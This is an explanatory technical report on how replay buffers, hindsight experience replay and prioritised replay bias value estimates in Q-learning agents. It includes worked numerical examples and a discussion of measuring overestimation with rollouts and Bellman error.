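# How replay buffers and hindsight experience replay bias value estimates in reinforcement learning

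## How agents learn values from stored and relabelled experience

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Experience replay stores a record of those trials and trains the agent on it repeatedly. Hindsight experience replay also relabels failed attempts as though the agent had been aiming for whatever it reached. Both methods let an agent learn more from the same amount of experience, but they can also make its estimates of future reward less accurate. Many agents choose actions by comparing these estimates, so the errors can lead them to choose worse actions.

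### States, returns and Q-values

At each step, an agent observes a state s, such as the position of a robot arm or the picture on a game screen, and takes an action a. It then receives a numerical reward r, and the environment moves to a new state s′. The record (s, a, r, s′) is called a transition, and a run of transitions from a starting state to an end point is an episode. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy.

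A good action may pay off only much later. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play seven Atari video games from the screen image, and they point out that feedback about an action may arrive only after many thousands of steps. The agent therefore tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

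R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead adds 7.29 to the return.

The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action there and following a given policy from then on. "Expected" means averaged over chance, since the same action in the same state can have different results. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy could choose actions without planning, by taking the one with the highest value in each state.

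### The Q-learning update

The agent does not know these values and has to estimate them. Q-learning, the algorithm behind most of the work on replay, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after each transition. *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (2021) sets out the rule for an agent that keeps its estimates in a table, with one entry for each pair of state and action:

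Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, ·)]

The expression in square brackets is the training target, and max Q(s′, ·) is the highest current estimate among the actions available in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target.

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The current estimate for the action just taken is 2, the reward was 1, and the two actions available in the next state have estimates of 5 and 3. The target uses the higher estimate, so it is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the new estimate is (1 − 0.1) × 2 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 2.35.

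Only the 1 in that target came from the environment, and the other 4.5 came from the agent's own table. Using the agent's estimate for the next state in the training target is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from a single step without waiting for the episode to end, but it also spreads errors from one state to another. If the best next action were really worth 4 instead of 5, the target should have been 4.6. If the agent repeated this update many times with the estimate of 5 unchanged, its value for the earlier action would settle 0.9 too high, and part of that error would spread to the states that lead there. The max also tends to push values upwards, because the largest of several noisy estimates is often one that is too high. A learned value that exceeds the return the agent would actually get is called an overestimation.

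### Learning from another policy's experience

Agents explore because an agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never find out whether the others were better than estimated. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of play and then held it there. Such an agent learns off-policy, meaning that it gathers data with one policy, which is partly random, while estimating the values of another, which always takes the highest-valued action. Training on stored experience also requires off-policy learning, because the agent's policy has usually changed by the time it trains on an old transition.

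Q-learning can use transitions collected by older versions of the agent because the reward and next state s′ depend only on the state s, the action a and the environment, not on why the agent chose a. The target also ignores what the older agent did after reaching s′ and instead uses the value of the best action available there, according to current estimates. A transition from a clumsy early version of the agent therefore remains a valid sample of what a does in s, provided the rules of the environment have not changed.

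Some algorithms can learn inaccurate values when they replay actions that their current policy would no longer take. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) compared eight kinds of learning agent in a simulated world of food, obstacles and moving enemies. Half of them learned one value per state. If such an agent has switched to a good action in some state and then replays a bad one from its past, its value for that state falls. A Q-learning agent learns a separate value for each action in a state, so replaying the bad action lowers only that action's value.

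Q-learning with a lookup table can replay bad actions without harm. Lin reports that the convergence guarantee for the tabular algorithm requires only that the agent try every action in every state an unlimited number of times, along with some weak conditions. He warned that this does not carry over to neural networks, where a correction for one state also shifts the estimates for many others. His own network-based Q-learning agents did about equally well whether they left out of replay actions with a probability below 10%, 1% or 0.1% under the current policy, but they did badly when they replayed every action.

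The justification also covers only one-step targets. A multi-step return is a target that adds up several recorded rewards before it bootstraps, so it includes rewards that resulted from the older policy's later choices.

### The replay buffer

Lin, who named experience replay, observed that the basic algorithms use each experience to adjust the networks once and then throw it away, which is wasteful when some experiences are rare and others, such as those that involve damage, are costly to obtain. His agents stored their experience and replayed games drawn at random from the most recent 100.

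Mnih and colleagues brought the idea to deep learning with the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that takes in a state and puts out one Q-value for each action. The agent works in a loop:

1. It takes an action by the ε-greedy rule and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It writes the transition into a replay buffer, a store with a fixed capacity. Once the buffer is full, each new transition overwrites the oldest.
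3. It draws a small batch of transitions from the buffer, 32 in the Atari experiments, with the same chance for every transition in the store.
4. For each one it computes the target r + γ · max Q(s′, ·), or simply r if the episode ended there, and adjusts the network's weights a little to shrink the squared gap between target and estimate.

Later versions usually compute the targets with a second copy of the network that changes more slowly, so that the targets do not shift with every adjustment.

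Mnih and colleagues adopted the buffer partly for Lin's reason, that each transition can be used in many updates. Their other two reasons come from using neural networks. First, successive frames of a game look nearly alike, and a network learns inefficiently from near-duplicates, whereas a random draw from the buffer mixes old and new frames. Second, an agent that trains only on fresh data can fall into a feedback loop. If "move left" currently has the highest value, most new data comes from the left side of the screen, and if "move right" overtakes it, most comes from the right. They argued that a buffer filled by many past policies smooths out these swings. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, an article on the version of DQN that *Nature* published in 2015, disabling replay severely worsened performance.

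The DQN Atari agent kept the one million most recent frames, and one million transitions is now the conventional capacity. How often the agent reuses each transition is a separate choice. It depends on the replay ratio, which is the number of gradient updates per new environment step, and on the batch size, since one update on a batch of 32 uses 32 stored transitions. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reports that DQN replays each transition eight times on average. In *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay*, the agent makes one update on each new transition and M replay updates after every K steps.

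Uniform sampling is simple, but Mnih and colleagues, who used it, called it limited because it gives every transition equal importance and the buffer discards transitions by age alone. *Prioritized Experience Replay* instead samples some transitions more often than others. Sampling theory addresses how non-uniform sampling affects the value estimates.

Replay is still widely used. DQN and its descendants depend on it, as do DDPG and SAC, two standard algorithms for continuous actions such as the movement of a joint. DDPG and SAC train a second network, the actor, to propose an action, and the training target uses that action instead of the max. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents replay and the slower target network as ideas for stabilising deep Q-learning. PPO, another common algorithm, learns from recent episodes and then discards them instead of keeping a long-term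 store.

### Hindsight experience replay

A replay buffer is of little use if it contains no successful attempts. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, illustrate the problem with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. A row of 40 bits has about a trillion possible patterns, so an agent that starts by acting at random will in practice only ever receive −1, and better exploration hardly helps. Plain DQN solved the task only up to 13 bits, but with hindsight experience replay it solved the task up to 50.

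The method applies to agents that take a goal g as an additional input, so that the Q-value becomes Q(s, a, g). It requires a reward function that the program can evaluate for any goal, and a way to find, for any state, a goal which that state satisfies. For a robot that pushes a box, the goal is a position on the table and the achieved goal is wherever the box now stands. Hindsight relabelling then proceeds as follows:

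1. The agent receives a commanded goal g and plays an episode in pursuit of it.
2. It stores every transition with g and with the reward that g implies.
3. For each transition it selects k further goals from those the episode actually achieved.
4. For each of these goals, g′, it recomputes the reward and stores another copy of the transition with g′ in place of g. The state, the action and the next state stay as they were.
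5. It trains on batches from the mixed buffer with an off-policy algorithm such as DQN or DDPG.

In a grid of three columns and three rows, with cells written as (column, row), an agent starts at (1, 1) and has three moves to reach (1, 3). It moves right, up and right, and ends at (3, 2). The table lists the three transitions with the commanded goal, (1, 3), and with the final cell, (3, 2), as the relabelled goal.

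| State | Action | Next state | Reward for commanded goal (1, 3) | Reward for relabelled goal (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | right | (2, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| (2, 1) | up | (2, 2) | −1 | −1 |
| (2, 2) | right | (3, 2) | −1 | 0 |

Under the commanded goal, (1, 3), all three transitions have the same reward, so the agent learns only that none of these moves reached the goal. When the goal is relabelled as (3, 2), the last move succeeds, and bootstrapping propagates that success to the earlier moves. If γ = 0.9 and the episode ends at the goal, the values of the three moves for this goal approach −1.9, −1 and 0. The agent has learned a route to (3, 2), even though it was commanded to reach (1, 3). Because one network serves all goals, this may help it reach others.

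Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several ways to choose the goals. The simplest uses the final state for every transition, as in the table. The "future" strategy draws k random states from those the agent visited later in the same episode. For the first move in the grid, it could choose (2, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 2), and choosing (2, 1) would make the reward for that move 0. For the last move, it could choose only (3, 2). On three simulated tasks with a robot arm, "future" with k at 4 or 8 did best. No other strategy came close to solving the hardest task, in which the arm had to hit a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach. DDPG without relabelling solved none of the three tasks.

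One transition in five keeps its original goal when k = 4, and one in nine when k = 8. Performance fell at higher values of k, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute to the smaller share of ordinary data.

Relabelling depends on off-policy learning even more plainly than replay does, because an agent told to reach (3, 2) would probably have acted differently if told to reach (1, 3). In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) make this point about relabelled data in general. They call relabelling ubiquitous for tasks whose reward is a plain success or failure that ends the attempt. Newer methods also build on relabelling. For example, *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the relabelled buffer and adds terms to the training objective that draw the policy towards actions that reached goals in the past.

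### Three meanings of bias

Lei and colleagues write that hindsight relabelling "may introduce some bias" during training. Taken alone, this could mean that the training targets are wrong on average, that the learned values are wrong, or that the training data contains too much of some situations and too little of others. An agent can have any one of these faults without the other two.

A biased target is one that stays wrong after averaging over all the samples that the agent trains on for a given state, action and goal. Relabelling can produce such a target when an action's result depends on chance. In a version of the grid with a slippery floor, one move in ten carries the agent to the right, whatever it chose. Suppose the agent chooses "up" at (2, 2), slips, and lands on (3, 2). The relabelled transition records "up" as a move that reached (3, 2) and earned a reward of 0. If the buffer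 pairs this move with this goal only when a slip has occurred, the average recorded reward is 0, whereas the true average is −0.9. More episodes do not help, because every new example is selected in the same way. This is hindsight bias, the error that arises when a goal is chosen because the episode happened to reach it. Andrychowicz and colleagues justify replaying an episode with an arbitrary goal on the grounds that the goal influences the agent's actions but not the environment's dynamics. A goal picked from the outcome is not arbitrary in that sense. This causes no bias in the bit-flipping task, because each action has exactly one possible result.

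A value error is a gap between the learned Q-value and the return the agent would actually obtain. Biased targets can cause one, but so can chance alone. Lin describes an action that brings a large penalty 80% of the time and no penalty otherwise. If the penalty is 10 and later rewards are ignored, the action's true value is −8. An agent might start with that estimate, try the action once without being penalised, and replay the experience ten times with a learning rate of 0.1. Its estimate would rise to about −2.8, making a dangerous action look fairly safe. If it had been penalised instead, its estimate would have fallen to about −9.3. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average −8, so the procedure is right on average even though each individual agent's estimate is wrong. Unlike hindsight bias, this error shrinks as the agent gathers more experience of the action.

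A skewed sample contains some states or actions more often than others. In a table, this need not distort any value, because extra visits to (2, 2) speed up learning about that cell but leave its average target unchanged. The skew matters more in a neural network, which cannot fit every state exactly and will fit the frequent ones best. Sampling is outcome-dependent when the frequency of a transition in the sample depends on how it turned out, and this biases the target even in a table. For example, a buffer that returns the slips at (2, 2) more often than the ordinary moves from the same cell gives a wrong picture of what "up" does there.

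Researchers have looked for these faults using proofs and experiments on live and fixed buffers, robot tasks with random events, offline benchmarks and language-model agents. A proof can establish that a target is biased under stated assumptions, but only experiments can show how large the value error grows in a trained network and how the agent then behaves. Such experiments first require a way to measure that error.

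## How bias in a value estimate is measured

A Q-value is a prediction of a return, so the direct way to check it is to let the agent act and see what return it gets. The experimenter puts the agent in state s, makes it take action a, lets it follow its policy until the episode ends, and adds up the discounted rewards. Because chance affects the result, the experimenter repeats the run many times. Each run is a rollout, and the average return is a Monte Carlo estimate of the true value. The error is then:

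error = Q(s, a) − average measured return

A positive error is an overestimation.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching an exit and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Its network predicts a value of 6.5 for stepping left. In four rollouts, the agent collects the reward three steps ahead twice and five steps ahead once, and in the last it falls into a pit. The discounted returns are 7.29, 7.29, 5.90 and 0, which average 5.12, so the estimate is too high by 6.5 − 5.12 = 1.38. Four rollouts are too few to trust this difference, because the average has a standard error of about 1.7, which is larger than the difference. If 400 rollouts gave the same average and spread, the standard error would be about 0.17 and the overestimation would be clear.

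Papers differ in which number they subtract. *QSIM* (2026), a paper on teams of learning agents, subtracts the true value from the estimate, as this report does. *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025), a paper on control problems, subtracts the critic's estimate from the true value, so an overestimate appears as a negative number.

### Double DQN and twin critics

Comparing value estimates with actual returns became established through work on overestimation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) made this comparison for DQN on Atari games, using six random seeds. During training, they averaged the network's highest Q-value in each state over evaluation phases of 125,000 steps. Afterwards, they ran the best policy for several episodes and averaged the discounted return from every state it visited. Without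 bias, the two averages would agree at the end of training. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, and in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose.

Double DQN reduces the upward bias that the max introduces into the training target. It uses the current network to choose the next action and the slower target network to value it. Suppose the current network rates two actions at 5 and 3, while the target network rates them at 4 and 4.5. DQN would use the target network's maximum, 4.5. Double DQN would choose the first action, which the current network rates higher, and use the target network's value for it, 4. The median score across the games rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%.

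Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, measured overestimation in DDPG's value network, the critic. On two simulated walking tasks, they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return of 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy from states in the replay buffer. The critic's estimates were clearly too high. An adaptation of Double DQN helped little, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks give nearly the same values.

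They instead trained two critics and used the lower estimate in the target:

r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Twin critics of this kind are now common in TD3, which Fujimoto and his co-authors built on DDPG, and in SAC. Taking the minimum of the two critics can make value estimates too low. Fujimoto and his co-authors preferred underestimation to overestimation because the actor avoids undervalued actions, so its updates don't spread the error. Underestimation can still hurt performance. According to *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025), SAC agents with small actor networks underestimated values, and using the mean or maximum of the two critics instead could improve their performance.

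### A current version of the test

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, measured overestimation in 57 Atari games with five seeds per game. After every 250,000 training steps, the agent played for 125,000 steps with almost no exploration (ε = 0.001). They recorded the predicted Q-value and the discounted return that followed for every state and action in the completed episodes, then subtracted the average return from the average prediction.

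By this measure, Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents earned no reward. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the overestimation to the target network, which is meant to provide a check on the main network but is only an older copy of it. Their algorithm trains two Q-functions, each of which estimates the value of the actions the other selects. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games.

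### What distorts the comparison

A measured return is a fair reference only if it counts the same rewards as the Q-value, over the same span of time and under the same policy.

When a time limit cuts an episode short, the measured return covers fewer steps than the value estimate. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step of a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99. The true value is 100. If the experimenter stops the episode after 100 steps, the measured return from the start is only 63.4, so a perfectly accurate network appears to overestimate by 36.6. If training treated the time limit as a real ending, however, the shorter return would be the right reference. Nagarajan and colleagues account for the missing rewards by adding the network's own discounted Q-value for the state where the episode stopped. The reference then depends partly on the network being tested, but their limit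 was 27,000 steps, and in an episode of that length, over 98% of steps came so long before the cutoff that discounting reduced the added Q-value to less than 0.5% of its size.

Some agents also learn values that include more than the task's reward. SAC adds an entropy bonus at each step, which is larger when the policy is more random. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) defines SAC's Q-value to include the bonuses from the next state onwards. If the bonus is 0.05 per step and γ is 0.99, these add up to 4.95 in a task without end, so a perfectly accurate critic would appear 4.95 too high when compared with the plain return. With continuous actions the entropy can be negative, which makes an accurate critic appear too low. Adding the same bonuses to the measured return corrects the comparison. Atari agents need a similar adjustment.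 They usually train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so the experimenter has to clip the rewards in the test as well.

The choice of policy matters because Q-learning estimates the value of always taking the best-rated action. If the agent explores heavily during the test, its returns fall and the network appears to overestimate. But an agent with no randomness can get stuck. In Breakout, the player must press "fire" to launch the ball after losing a life, and an agent that always prefers another button there will never score again.

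Measuring bias only at the start state can miss large errors. Suppose the first move leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, and the network values one room 3 too high and the other 3 too low. The two errors cancel at the start, but the agent will act on wrong values in both rooms. Testing every state the policy visits avoids this. Starting from buffer states, as Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger did, also covers states that the current policy rarely reaches.

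Extra rollouts cannot make up for too few training runs. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) separates a critic's error into a systematic bias and noise that averages to zero over random initialisations and training runs. Suppose five agents, trained identically except for the seed, have errors of +4, −1, +3, −2 and +1. The average is +1 with a standard error of about 1.1, so the evidence for any bias is weak. An experimenter who trained only the first agent would report an error of +4. Running thousands more rollouts would make that measurement more precise but give no information about agents trained with other seeds.

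The Monte Carlo reference can also be wrong. *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* compares critics and rollout averages with the true value function. The rollout averages also had errors, which depended partly on the size of the simulation time step.

### Errors in level and errors in ranking

Even an accurately measured average error can mislead, because an agent that picks the highest-valued action uses only the order of the values. The table gives the true values of two actions and the estimates from three hypothetical networks.

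| | Value of left | Value of right | Average error | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 | 9.5 | – | left |
| Network A | 15 | 14.5 | +5 | left |
| Network B | 10 | 10.1 | +0.3 | right |
| Network C | 9.4 | 10.1 | 0 | right |

Network A has by far the largest error, but it is the only one that leads the agent to the better action. Both of its estimates are too high by the same amount, so this error of level doesn't change their ranking. Networks B and C have ranking errors, even though network C's average bias is zero.

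Van Hasselt and colleagues also note that uniform overestimation need not harm the policy, and they report that DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns. SAC's actor is likewise unaffected when the critic's values for all actions in a state shift by the same amount. Kleuker and colleagues tested whether SAC would improve if its critic learned only how much better each action is than the policy's average. SAC did not improve, which suggests that fitting the overall level of the values was not what limited the critic on their 14 tasks.

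A level error doesn't change which action looks best within a state, but it can cause a ranking error in the state before it. If the values in one room are all 5 too high and those in another are accurate, the agent still chooses correctly inside either room. But at the door between them, bootstrapping with γ = 0.9 makes moving into the first room look 4.5 better than it is, which may reverse the agent's choice.

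Rollouts that only follow the agent's policy cannot show a ranking error directly. With network B, the agent always goes right, so the test shows that right is overvalued by 0.6 but provides no measured return for left. To check the ranking, the experimenter has to reset the environment to the same state and have the agent take each action in turn. This is easy in most simulators but often impractical on a physical robot.

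Lower overestimation does not always lead to better play. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave their two Q-functions entirely separate networks, overestimation fell so far that many values became too low. This version scored 23% above Double DQN overall, while the version with shared layers scored 31% above it. Giving each separate network its own replay buffer as well reduced the estimates further and substantially harmed performance. Separating the networks and their data also makes learning harder, so these results do not show that overestimation is harmless, but they do show that a paper needs to report scores alongside value errors.

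### Why a low Bellman error is not enough

Rollouts are slow, and with a fixed buffer they may be impossible. A cheaper check is the Bellman error, which is the gap between an estimate and its own expected training target:

Bellman error = Q(s, a) − expected value of [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action that the policy takes in the next state. If the Bellman error is zero for every state and action, all the values are correct. However, a small Bellman error or a falling training loss does not guarantee that the values are nearly correct.

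*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that a small Bellman error can accompany a large value error. The Bellman error equals the value error in the current state minus γ times the expected value error in the next state, so errors in the same direction largely cancel. With γ = 0.99, a network whose values are all 100 too high has a Bellman error of 100 − 99 = 1. A network whose values are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1. The paper proves that, at this discount factor, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error between about 0.5 and 100.

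Even this loose guarantee fails when the buffer is missing transitions. Suppose no action ever earns a reward, so every true value is 0, and the buffer contains a single transition from state A to state B. With γ = 0.9, a network could assign 9 to A and 10 to B. The target for A is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the Bellman error over the whole buffer is zero, even though the value of A is wrong by 9. The buffer contains no transition from B that could correct B's value.

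The same paper tested this on simulated robots, using two methods for evaluating a fixed policy. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts both Q(s, a) and Q(s′, a′) to close the gap between them. Fitted Q-evaluation adjusts only Q(s, a) and keeps the target fixed, as DQN does with its target network. The table gives the results for the humanoid robot, with the value error as a fraction of the average true value. The noisy data came from a version of the policy that took a random action half the time and added noise to its other actions.

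| Training data | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy itself | Residual minimisation | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| From the policy itself | Fitted Q-evaluation | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| From the noisy version | Residual minimisation | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| From the noisy version | Fitted Q-evaluation | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisy data, residual minimisation had a Bellman error thousands of times smaller than the other method's, but its value error was six times larger. Among networks trained by the same method and tested on the policy's own data, the Bellman error still correlated strongly with the value error. However, it cannot be used to rank different methods, and it is least reliable on off-policy data, the kind a replay buffer contains.

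A similar problem occurs in training language models, where a critic may predict the final reward from a partly written answer. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) tracked explained variance, which is 1 when predictions fit their targets perfectly. When the targets contained the critic's own earlier estimates, explained variance quickly approached 1 while training remained unstable. They therefore trained and scored the critic against the reward each answer actually received. Explained variance still cannot detect a constant error, because adding the same amount to every prediction leaves it unchanged. Checking the range of the predictions revealed some of the errors in their experiments. Every reward was 0 or 1, so the expected reward had to lie between 0 and 1, but a critic with no limit on its output predicted values outside that range.

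## What theory shows about sampling from a replay buffer

When an agent stores its value estimates in a table, sampling an action more often than others causes no lasting error, but sampling one of the action's outcomes more often than it occurs usually biases the estimate of that action's value, no matter how much data the agent collects.

### Sampling by action and sampling by outcome

Suppose a robot at the edge of a gap can jump. Half the time the jump succeeds and earns 10, and otherwise it earns nothing. The episode ends either way, so the jump's true value is 5. If the agent samples jumps from the buffer five times as often as other moves, it updates its estimate of this value more often, but the estimate still settles at 5 because half of the sampled jumps are successes. If the agent instead samples successful jumps three times as often as failed ones, three-quarters of the sampled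 jumps are successes and the estimate settles at 7.5.

The same holds for any agent with a table of values and one-step targets. Let p be the probability that action a in state s produces a particular reward r and next state s′, and let w be the relative weight that sampling gives to that transition. Repeated updates bring the table to the point where

Q(s, a) = Σ p · w · [r + γ · max Q(s′, ·)] ÷ Σ p · w

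Both sums run over the possible outcomes of the action. If w depends only on the state and the action, it is the same in every term and cancels, which leaves the ordinary Q-learning target. If w depends on r or s′, it does not cancel, and the agent learns correct values for an environment with different outcome probabilities from the real one.

Sampling can become outcome-dependent before the agent draws a batch. A buffer that keeps only high-scoring episodes favours lucky outcomes, even if the agent samples uniformly from what remains. Hindsight relabelling is also outcome-dependent, because it chooses a goal that the episode happened to reach. Overwriting the oldest transitions does not introduce this dependence, because a transition's age does not depend on how the action turned out.

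Lin's condition that the agent keep trying every action in every state still applies, and the learning rate must shrink over time. Real agents have limited data, use neural networks and often train on multi-step returns. Each of these can cause errors even when sampling does not depend on outcomes.

### Limited data and the max

Suppose two actions each give a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chance, so both have a true value of 0, and the buffer holds two samples of each. Each action's average reward is +1 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/2 and −1 with probability 1/4. Both averages are unbiased, but Q-learning uses the larger of the two, which is +1 with probability 7/16, 0 with probability 8/16 and −1 with probability 1/16. Its expected value is therefore 7/16 − 1/16 = 0.375.

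More replay does not help, because it only brings the table closer to the averages of the same four samples. The proof in *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* must account for this problem. The random error in an update averages zero if the transition is fresh, but if it is replayed, the error averages the difference between the buffer's mean and the environment's.

The expected maximum falls to about 0.04 with 200 samples of each action, but rises to about 0.94 with ten such actions and two samples of each. Bootstrapping then adds up the errors from successive states. If γ = 0.9 and the agent passes through a long chain of such two-action states, each with its own two samples per action, the estimate at the start approaches 0.375 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 3.75, although no policy can earn more than 0 on average.

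An agent could avoid the error by using one sample of each action to choose between them and the other sample to value the chosen action. The expected estimate would then be 0, because the luck that affected the choice would not affect the valuation. Double DQN uses one network to choose an action and another to value it, but both learn from the same buffer. If both fitted the four samples exactly, they would give identical averages, and the expected estimate would still be 0.375.

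### One network for many states

A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so the mix of states in the buffer can change the values it learns, even if sampling does not depend on outcomes.

As an extreme case, suppose an agent must use a single number θ as its value estimate for two states, one worth 0 and the other worth 1. If 80% of the samples come from the state worth 0, training minimises 0.8 × θ² + 0.2 × (θ − 1)², which gives θ = 0.2. If only 20% come from that state, θ = 0.8. Now suppose the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 instead of entering either state. It always takes the reward when θ = 0.2, even if it could enter the state worth 1, and never takes it when θ = 0.8, even if the alternative is the state worth 0. The mix of samples in the buffer therefore determines which mistake the agent makes. A network large enough to distinguish the states could fit both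 values.

Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Deep Q-Learning*, prove that the network's weights approach a point where the average update is zero, with the average taken over the limiting distribution of states and actions in the training updates. Replay shapes that distribution because it determines which transitions each batch contains. If the agent rarely or never trains on the best action in some group of states, the theorem gives no reason to expect an accurate value for that action there. They offer this as an explanation for why trained agents play well in some situations and badly in others.

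The theorem assumes a learning rate that shrinks on a suitable schedule, rewards and transitions that vary continuously with the state, and a network with smooth activation functions, which the usual DQN network lacks. The analysis also leaves out the target network. Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier describe the end point as a local minimum of the average squared Bellman error, but the proof shows only that the average update there is zero. Such a point need not be a minimum, because Q-learning treats the target as fixed when it computes an update.

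They also assume that the weights stay bounded, which rules out the worst failure, where the weights grow without limit. Suppose a network has one weight, θ, and values state A at θ and state B at 2θ. The agent always moves from A to B, the episode then ends, and there are no rewards. Both true values are 0, so θ = 0 is exactly right. But if θ starts above 0 and γ = 0.9, the target for A is 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ, which is higher than A's current value. With a learning rate of 0.1, an update on A changes θ to 1.08θ. This also raises the value of B, which moves the target for A further away. After 100 such updates, θ is about 2,200 times its starting value.

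Updates on B prevent this if they are frequent enough. B's target is 0, so each update on B reduces θ to 0.6θ. An agent that trains on its own complete episodes samples A and B equally often, so θ shrinks towards 0. With a very small learning rate, θ grows only if more than five-sixths of the sampled transitions start in A. That skew depends only on the state, so it would be harmless if each state's value were stored separately in a table.

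Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad". It can make value estimates diverge, yet DQN combines all three and usually works. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt and colleagues examined why by testing many versions of DQN on Atari games. With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value could exceed 100. Many runs produced estimates above that limit, but the estimates rarely grew without bound, and a separate target network made excessive values less common.

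### Prioritised replay

Prioritised replay makes sampling depend on outcomes by favouring transitions with a large temporal-difference error δ, the gap between the training target and the current estimate. The agent is expected to learn most from these transitions. Each transition is drawn with probability proportional to |δ|^α, where α sets the strength of the preference. With α = 0 every transition is equally likely, and with α = 1 the probability is proportional to the size of the error.

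A large error can come from an unlikely outcome as well as from a wrong estimate. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives nothing, so its true value is 0.1. The buffer holds one rewarded attempt and nine unrewarded ones, and the agent's estimate is already correct. The rewarded attempt has an error of 0.9 and each of the others has an error of −0.1. With α = 1, the priorities add up to 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, so the rewarded attempt makes up half of all samples and training pushes the correct estimate upwards.

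The estimate q stops rising when the upward and downward pulls are equal. With squared loss, each sample pulls in proportion to its error, and sampling multiplies that pull by the size of the error again:

0.1 × (1 − q)² = 0.9 × q²

This gives q = 0.25, which is two and a half times the true value. The agent would rank this action above one whose reward is always 0.2. Prioritisation pushes the estimate towards the rarer outcome, so it can also make the estimate too low. If the action gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, its estimate would settle at 0.75.

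*Prioritized Experience Replay*, which introduced the method for deep networks, corrects the bias with importance weights. The agent multiplies each update by

weight = (1 ÷ (N × P))^β

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer, P is the probability of drawing this one, and β sets the strength of the correction. In the example, the rewarded attempt has P = 0.5 and, with β = 1, a weight of 1 ÷ (10 × 0.5) = 0.2. Each unrewarded attempt has P = 0.1 ÷ 1.8 and a weight of 1.8. The average upward pull is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09, the average downward pull is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the correct estimate stays where it is.

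The table shows where the estimate settles for other settings, if every priority is up to date.

| Priority exponent α | Correction β | Learned value (true value 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform replay) | any | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| any | 1 | 0.10 |

Agents often start with β at about 0.4 and raise it to 1 only by the end of training, so the values are biased for much of the run. Another problem, discussed in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026), is that implementations commonly divide every weight by the largest one in the batch, which changes the average update. In a batch of one, the weight is always 1, so the correction disappears. Priorities also go out of date, because the agent recalculates a transition's error only when it trains on that transition.

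Even with correct sampling, a value estimate converges to the true average only if that average minimizes the expected loss. Many DQN implementations use the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof consider an action that pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Its true value is 1. Minimizing squared loss would give that value, but minimizing the Huber loss with a threshold of 1 gives about 0.01, even under uniform sampling.

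### Separating the choice of action from the choice of outcome

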